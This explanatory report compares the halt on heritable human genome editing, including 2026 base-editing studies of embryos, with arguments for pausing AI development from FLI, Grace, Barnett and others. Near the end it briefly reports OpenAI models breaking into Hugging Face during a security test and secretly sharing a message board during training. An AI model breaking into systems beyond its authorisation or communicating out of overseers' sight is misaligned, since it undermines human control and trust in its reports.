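The safety argument against editing embryos became stronger soon after the 2019 call. CRISPR in its usual form cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break, which early embryos do badly. In work published in 2020, Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos with a faulty copy of the gene EYS. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost the entire chromosome. Egli told The New York Times (2026) that the consequences were "absolutely catastrophic", and many scientists and bioethicists took the results as further evidence that editing embryos was far too risky.

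Base editing changes a single DNA letter into another and nicks one strand of DNA instead of cutting both. In June 2026 Egli's group reported trying it on human embryos in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They targeted two sites, one in PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and the other in a pair of genes for fetal haemoglobin. They chose these sites because other scientists had studied them well, and they did not transfer any embryo to a uterus.

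When the researchers injected the editor as a protein, 61% of the 77 cells examined for PCSK9 carried the intended change in both copies of the gene, 23% carried it in one copy and 16% were unedited. They found no large deletions, and the two targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells checked. In embryos treated with ordinary CRISPR for comparison, more than a third of the tests for the target genes did not detect the expected DNA, a sign of large deletions or lost chromosomes. About a third of the embryos injected with the protein after fertilisation developed normally for several days, but all 19 that received the editor as RNA stopped growing within the first few cell divisions.

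The experiment also showed why nobody should yet use the method to make a child. The team could test individual cells from nine embryos at the four-cell stage or later, and seven of those embryos were mosaics. With the guide molecule for the haemoglobin genes, the editor made unintended changes at 11 of 14 suspected sites, and at the worst site it changed about 37% of the DNA sequences examined. The team had picked those 14 sites after seeing CRISPR break chromosomes near them, so the result does not mean that most of the genome was at risk. With the PCSK9 guide, the editor changed only one unintended site, in fewer than 1% of sequences, so choosing guides carefully might solve much of the off-target problem.

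Mosaicism looks harder to solve. Jerabek and colleagues think the editor would have to act within about 5 to 12 hours of fertilisation, before the embryo copies its DNA. Clinics also could not be sure of detecting mosaic embryos, because they test a few cells from the outer layer, while the fetus develops from the inner cells. Testing every cell would destroy the embryo. The team concluded that clinical use "remains premature" and added that neither of its edits would qualify under the academies' 2020 report, which would allow only DNA variants already common in people.

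*Nature* published the study on 9 September (IOCB Prague, *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair*, 2026). According to the accompanying release, published by AZoLifeSciences as *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026), the risks "currently preclude" clinical use. A University of Cambridge (2026) group had reported its own base editing of human embryos in the same journal in June, disabling the NANOG gene to learn its role in early development. That team wanted broad public discussion and support before any clinical use (Nature Asia, 2026).

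Both studies fall within the laboratory research that the 2019 call exempted. Komor nevertheless thought the Columbia team might have broken the gentleman's agreement, and said the work "kind of opens the floodgates" to enhancement. Egli disagreed, saying that the toxicity the team had found could not be justified without a medical need. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said the work was not a breakthrough and did not establish safety across the genome. Genomic Prediction, a company that tests embryos for IVF patients, paid for part of the research, and three co-authors list it as an affiliation.

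In October 2026, bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued in the medical journal *JAMA* for enforceable international rules, which would go further than the voluntary pledges of 2019. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports their worry that commercial interest is moving faster than the science. Ross, who works at the University of Rochester, thinks US limits on federal funding for embryo research have left much of the work to private interests.

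### Why no further births have come to light

The European convention, the British act and the US rider all predate the call and would have stood in the way of a clinic in 2020 without it. China's new offence came later, but the scandal itself is an obvious cause. The academies announced their commission in the same issue of *Nature* as the call, so the call did not produce that either.

Yet law cannot be the whole explanation. Baylis and colleagues found 31 countries without a clear prohibition, and their survey left out almost half the world's countries. A determined clinic could have moved to one of these places, but no edited child is known to have been born in any of them.

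Weak demand probably accounts for some of this. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. When both parents carry cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a 75% chance of being free of the disease. Xue and Shang (2022), in *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*, conclude that editing would offer a medical benefit in only a few cases. However, embryo testing often fails to produce a baby, so Jerabek and colleagues think editing could help some couples by giving them more healthy embryos to transfer. Parents may also want to do more than avoid disease, since fertility companies already market embryo screening for height and intelligence. He Jiankui found volunteers even though their children had almost no medical need for the edit.

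Weak demand and technical risk both discouraged clinics throughout the period, and the record does not show which mattered more. A doctor who decided that the procedure was too dangerous for too few patients would have had no reason to say. Better base editing may eventually help to distinguish their effects, because it would reduce the risk without changing the number of couples who need the procedure.

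It is also hard to distinguish the effect of the call from that of He Jiankui's punishment, which followed nine months later. The best evidence concerns Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist who wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. His is the only known case of a scientist wanting to repeat something like He's experiment. Xue and Shang note that Rebrikov and the US-based researcher Shoukhrat Mitalipov openly described heritable editing as their ultimate aim even after the 18 signatories had published the call. Zou and colleagues say that Rebrikov did not go ahead because the Russian authorities had not given approval.

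The call may still have made officials more cautious, or helped keep broad societal consensus among the conditions that later bodies set. It may also have restrained people who, like Smith, wrongly believed that governments had adopted it. But such influence would leave little evidence, and no law or regulatory decision described here can be confidently credited to the call.

Someone may also have made another edited baby in secret. Even He Jiankui, who wanted recognition, kept his experiment from the public until the twins had been born. Anyone who repeated it after his conviction would have a strong reason never to announce it. His prison sentence may have deterred further experiments, but it also made the lack of announcements weaker evidence that none had taken place.

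## How the case is used in arguments about pausing AI

Writers on AI usually give the halt on heritable genome editing a single line, in a list of technologies that people have held back. The best-known of these lists is a footnote to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaign group that works on large-scale risks from technology. FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, with a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

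To show that a pause was possible, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in its open letter, "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects on society." The letter's fifth note gives the examples of "human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research, and eugenics". FLI gave no dates, laws or sources for these examples and did not mention the 2019 call.

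The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cites the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent, rather than the call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing. Asilomar suits a six-month pause better because the biologists who stopped work in 1974 expected a conference and then resumed under rules, while the halt on heritable editing has not led to a similar resumption.

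No joint pause followed the letter. AI development sped up, and Elon Musk, who had signed it, started his own AI company, as Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* points out.

### Germline editing as proof that restraint works

Three months before the letter, Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, made a fuller version of the hopeful argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace argued that people make real choices about technology and that economic pressure is weaker than most people assume. Grace's list of valuable technologies that people have neglected for safety or ethical reasons includes the genetic manipulation of humans. Countries barely pursue it even though it would make them more competitive, Grace wrote, and they have held back "without explicit coordination between those countries".

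The record mostly supports the point about coordination. No group of governments made the 2019 pledge, although some governments had coordinated explicitly through the European convention of 1997. The point about competitiveness is speculation, because nobody knows how to edit embryos in a way that would give a country an economic advantage.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, relied on a similar assumption in an October 2025 interview with The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*. He argued that someone could make a lot of money by cloning people and improving their DNA, but that scientists and the public had found the idea disgusting after discussions in the 1970s, and bans followed that stigma. "We've stopped a lot of very profitable tech before," he said.

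Most of the bans on germline editing were passed before anyone had a practical way to edit an embryo, so any profit was hypothetical and legislators took nothing away from an existing industry. Demand has been weak since. AI companies, by contrast, already had paying customers when FLI asked them to stop. The start-ups that announced plans for embryo editing in 2025 may provide a fairer test of Tegmark's claim, because their investors stand to lose money if the bans hold.

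*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the case to support a forecast rather than to advocate a pause. It lists germline editing among the technologies that public concern has impeded, as a reason to expect that people might also slow AI. It dates the halt to "about 2017", which is hard to reconcile with the record because Congress passed the US rider in 2015 and the 2017 expert report left open the possibility of heritable editing.

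In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and finds that they abandoned most of them. He thinks people underestimate such restraint because unbuilt technologies leave few records, and because observers assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Maas does not mention germline editing, but his argument is a fair reason not to attribute the whole germline record to weak demand.

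Maas also lists features that seem to have made restraint easier: a long, uncertain path to a payoff with nothing profitable to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. Germline editing has the first and the last. A company cannot earn anything from edited pregnancies until it is allowed to start one, and many people dislike the idea. AI developers, by contrast, sell each model while they build the next. Maas concludes that these features are absent or weaker in AI, so germline editing looks like one of the easier technologies to restrain.

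### The 2025 statement and the older conditions

FLI asked for more in its Statement on Superintelligence, which it had published by October 2025. The signatories want a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

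These conditions closely resemble the two that the 2015 summit set for heritable editing, which were that scientists resolve the safety issues and that society broadly agrees. The 2019 signatories kept both. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because FLI's announcement does not mention genome editing, and safety and public consent are obvious requirements for any dangerous technology.

The 2015 committee wanted consensus from society, whereas FLI wants consensus from scientists and "buy-in" from the public, a term that suggests approval of something others have planned. The conditions for genome editing applied to one proposed use at a time, while FLI's apply to a whole class of systems. The 2019 signatories said that the nation wishing to proceed must reach agreement. FLI did not say which public it meant, though it released a US poll in which 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence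 until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

The argument over the word "moratorium" has also recurred in the debate about AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The Hong Kong summit's organisers had avoided the word for similar reasons.

### The fear of a pause that never ends

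Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, uses the same history as a warning. He separates moratoriums that soon ended, such as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous), from those that governments later turned into indefinite bans. He puts germline editing in the second group. FLI's footnote therefore includes examples from both groups.

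Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He thought a temporary pause would probably be extended by default, because nobody could prove a new system safe if it might be hiding its intentions. A long pause would also let computing power accumulate, so governments would hesitate to end the pause and risk a sudden jump in capabilities.

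Britain and much of Europe had legislated on germline editing long before 2019, and governments never adopted the moratorium proposed that year. This is mostly the reverse of the order Barnett describes, in which a moratorium comes first and later becomes law. The US rider fits his account better because it is a temporary measure that has lasted. The proposed pauses have also grown longer. The 2019 signatories suggested five years, and in August 2026 Smith and Hunt asked for at least ten.

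But the safety condition remains unmet, as the mosaic embryos of 2026 showed. A halt that continues for that reason is working as its supporters intended. Barnett's charge would be much stronger if scientists had solved the safety problems and governments had still refused to reconsider.

Barnett worries more about enforcement. He estimated that training a human-level AI might eventually take about 10^24 calculations, which cost around $1 million in 2023, and he expected the price to keep falling. He argued that only a worldwide police state could then sustain a ban for more than a few decades. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that ordinary institutions have held back several technologies, including the genetic modification of humans, for about 50 years.

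Embryo editing is a useful test of this disagreement because it is already fairly cheap and the methods are public. Only one scientist is known to have broken the norm, even though no police state watches fertility clinics. This is evidence against the idea that a cheap technology must spread. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because Barnett's argument also depends on how much a defector would gain. He compares AI to tax havens, which survive because they enrich their host countries, whereas licensing He Jiankui's work would not have made any country rich.

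### Defectors

In *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, David Baltimore and Robin Lovell-Badge, the chair of the 2023 summit in London, draw lessons for AI from the case. They admit that their 2015 statement failed to stop He Jiankui. They know of no later attempt, but say they are "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint". Their modesty is persuasive because they had more reason than most to claim success. They still recommend that scientific leaders propose principles for using AI in research, and add that stricter governance may be necessary.

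Others base the same complaint on Asilomar rather than germline editing. In "Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make", published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser write that researchers' voluntary moratoriums "have rarely, if ever, proven sufficient". Josh Thorsteinson, in a comment on an online forum, points out that the 1974 pause did not stop the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. He thinks an AI pause would be even harder, because the field is larger, the rewards are greater and the pause would need to last much longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions voluntarily.

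The norm against heritable genome editing survived He Jiankui's breach. China imprisoned him and tightened its laws, and no other scientist gained by following him. A laboratory that broke an AI pause might gain a lead, which would give its rivals a reason to break the pause too. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that even the suspicion of cheating would be reason enough. Washington would not accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was observing it. The germline case offers little guidance on this problem because clinics and governments were not racing each other.

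### Who sets the terms of the debate

Other critics object more to who calls for a pause than to the pause itself. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, describe an "Asilomar model" in which invited experts choose the risks worth discussing, agree on principles and present the result to the public. They trace the model from the 1975 conference through three later examples: a 2015 meeting on germline editing that Paul Berg helped organise, the AI principles that FLI drew up at Asilomar in 2017, and the 2023 letter. They object that the letter offers society "a chance to adapt" to AI but not the power to shape it. They also cite Berg's 2008 warning that the model would fail once corporate scientists dominated a field.

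Critics had made similar arguments about germline editing before He Jiankui's experiment. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015), in *Human Genetic Engineering Demands more than a Moratorium*, responded to a call that biologists and ethicists had just published in *Science*. The Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *A prudent moratorium on editing our genes* rejects the assumption that experts must educate the public before a proper discussion can begin, arguing that the details of CRISPR cannot settle how people ought to act.

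The germline record supports part of this criticism. The Hong Kong organisers dropped the requirement of societal consensus without asking the public, and the 2019 signatories wrote far more about science than about society. However, parliaments made many of the binding rules, some of them decades before the summits. Asilomar did not settle the question of oversight for everyone either. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a citizens' board in 1976 that met twice a week through the autumn and demanded more oversight than the federal rules required. The city adopted its own ordinance in February 1977 and still became a centre of biotechnology.

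FLI has partly responded to its critics. Its staff wrote the 2023 letter with a few AI experts and heads of campaign groups, and other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. The 2025 statement's supporters include religious leaders, actors and former officials, and it makes public approval a condition. But a list of famous signatories and an opinion poll are not the kind of public discussion that Cambridge held.

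### The two cases compared

| | Heritable genome editing | The most powerful AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| What the halt covers | Clinical use; laboratory research continues | Training itself, above some limit |
| Prior law | 75 of 106 countries surveyed in 2020 prohibited it, five of them with possible exceptions | No general ban on training; some governments restrict particular models or uses |
| Who must give approval | National regulators and ethics committees | Usually the developer, with some government review |
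| Commercial demand | Small and mostly untested | Large, from consumers, businesses and armed forces |
| Substitutes | Embryo testing, donated eggs or sperm | Existing models and specialised tools, which leading developers do not accept as equivalent |
| How defection shows | A birth or an informant; a clinic could hide it | Chips and data centres are visible, but the work they do is harder to check |
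| Harm one defector can do | Injury to the edited children and possibly their descendants | Disputed, from limited damage to a worldwide catastrophe |
| Conditions for lifting | Resolved safety issues and broad societal consensus | Six months and shared rules (2023 letter); scientific consensus and public buy-in (2025 statement) |

The distinction between research and use matters most in the comparison with AI. Because the 2019 call exempted laboratory research, scientists could learn more about the safety of embryo editing without creating a child. Jamie Metzl, who served on the WHO's committee, wrote after Egli's 2026 study that the technical obstacles were becoming more manageable while governance lagged behind. AI developers have no equally safe setting for research. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. According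 to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI discovered only afterwards that its models had shared a message board through months of training. A ban only on releasing new models would not have covered either incident.

Some proposals would set different limits on what a pause covers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a long halt that would still permit specialised AI for biology and medicine, with more uses permitted as understanding improved. The halt would end once humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe.

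Approval is the only area where one rule already covers both technologies. A Chinese regulation, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, requires ethics reviews for human germ cell engineering, AI models that can manipulate public opinion, and highly autonomous systems that could endanger life.

### The 2019 scheme applied to AI

Under one kind of AI moratorium, every government would pledge to let nobody train a model above a fixed amount of computing power for a set period, such as five years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a moratorium of this kind, building on an earlier proposal for an international body to oversee it.

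The limit would start to fail before the five years were over, because the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance keeps falling. Barnett cites an estimate that it halved every nine months in computer vision. At that rate, after five years a developer could match a forbidden 2027 model with about a hundredth of the computing power. AI Impacts expects progress to slow sharply during a long pause, as money and talent move elsewhere, so the reduction might be much smaller. Even so, governments would have to keep lowering the limit. The 2019 signatories never had to consider this, because the definition of a pregnancy does not change.

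If the US government decided to let one company train a larger model to design drugs, the government, not the company, would give notice under the 2019 scheme. A notice about sickle-cell disease describes nearly everything a gene edit is for, but "drug design" describes only one use of a model that might also write software or plan a cyberattack. A useful notice would therefore have to cover the size of the training run, where it would take place, who could use the result and which test results would end it. Other governments would then have about two years to comment, during which a rival could prepare its own training run.

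The United States would next evaluate the proposal and judge whether American society agreed. The 2019 signatories did not say how a nation should measure agreement, so Congress might vote, or officials might rely on polls and public hearings. Other countries could object to the decision but could not block it. That arrangement is tolerable for embryo editing, because any effect on people in other countries would take generations. If FLI is right about superintelligence, one country's decision could endanger everyone at once, and other countries would want a veto, which they did not have under the 2019 scheme. If the danger is much smaller, national consent might be enough, but the reason for the five-year halt would also be weaker.

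The scheme would be easier to apply to AI in one respect, because governments would have fewer organisations to watch. Any competent fertility clinic might try embryo editing, whereas few companies can train the largest models, and those companies depend on a handful of chip suppliers.

### Halting one developer or all of them

Some employees of those companies want a joint slowdown. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics replied that the industry wanted Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves.

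A proposal summarised by Fudan University responds to that criticism. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors without making anyone much safer, so leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, with verification.

A government order that halts a single company has a similar weakness. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. According to Amir's article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the company pointed out that the vulnerability at issue could already be reproduced in rival systems.
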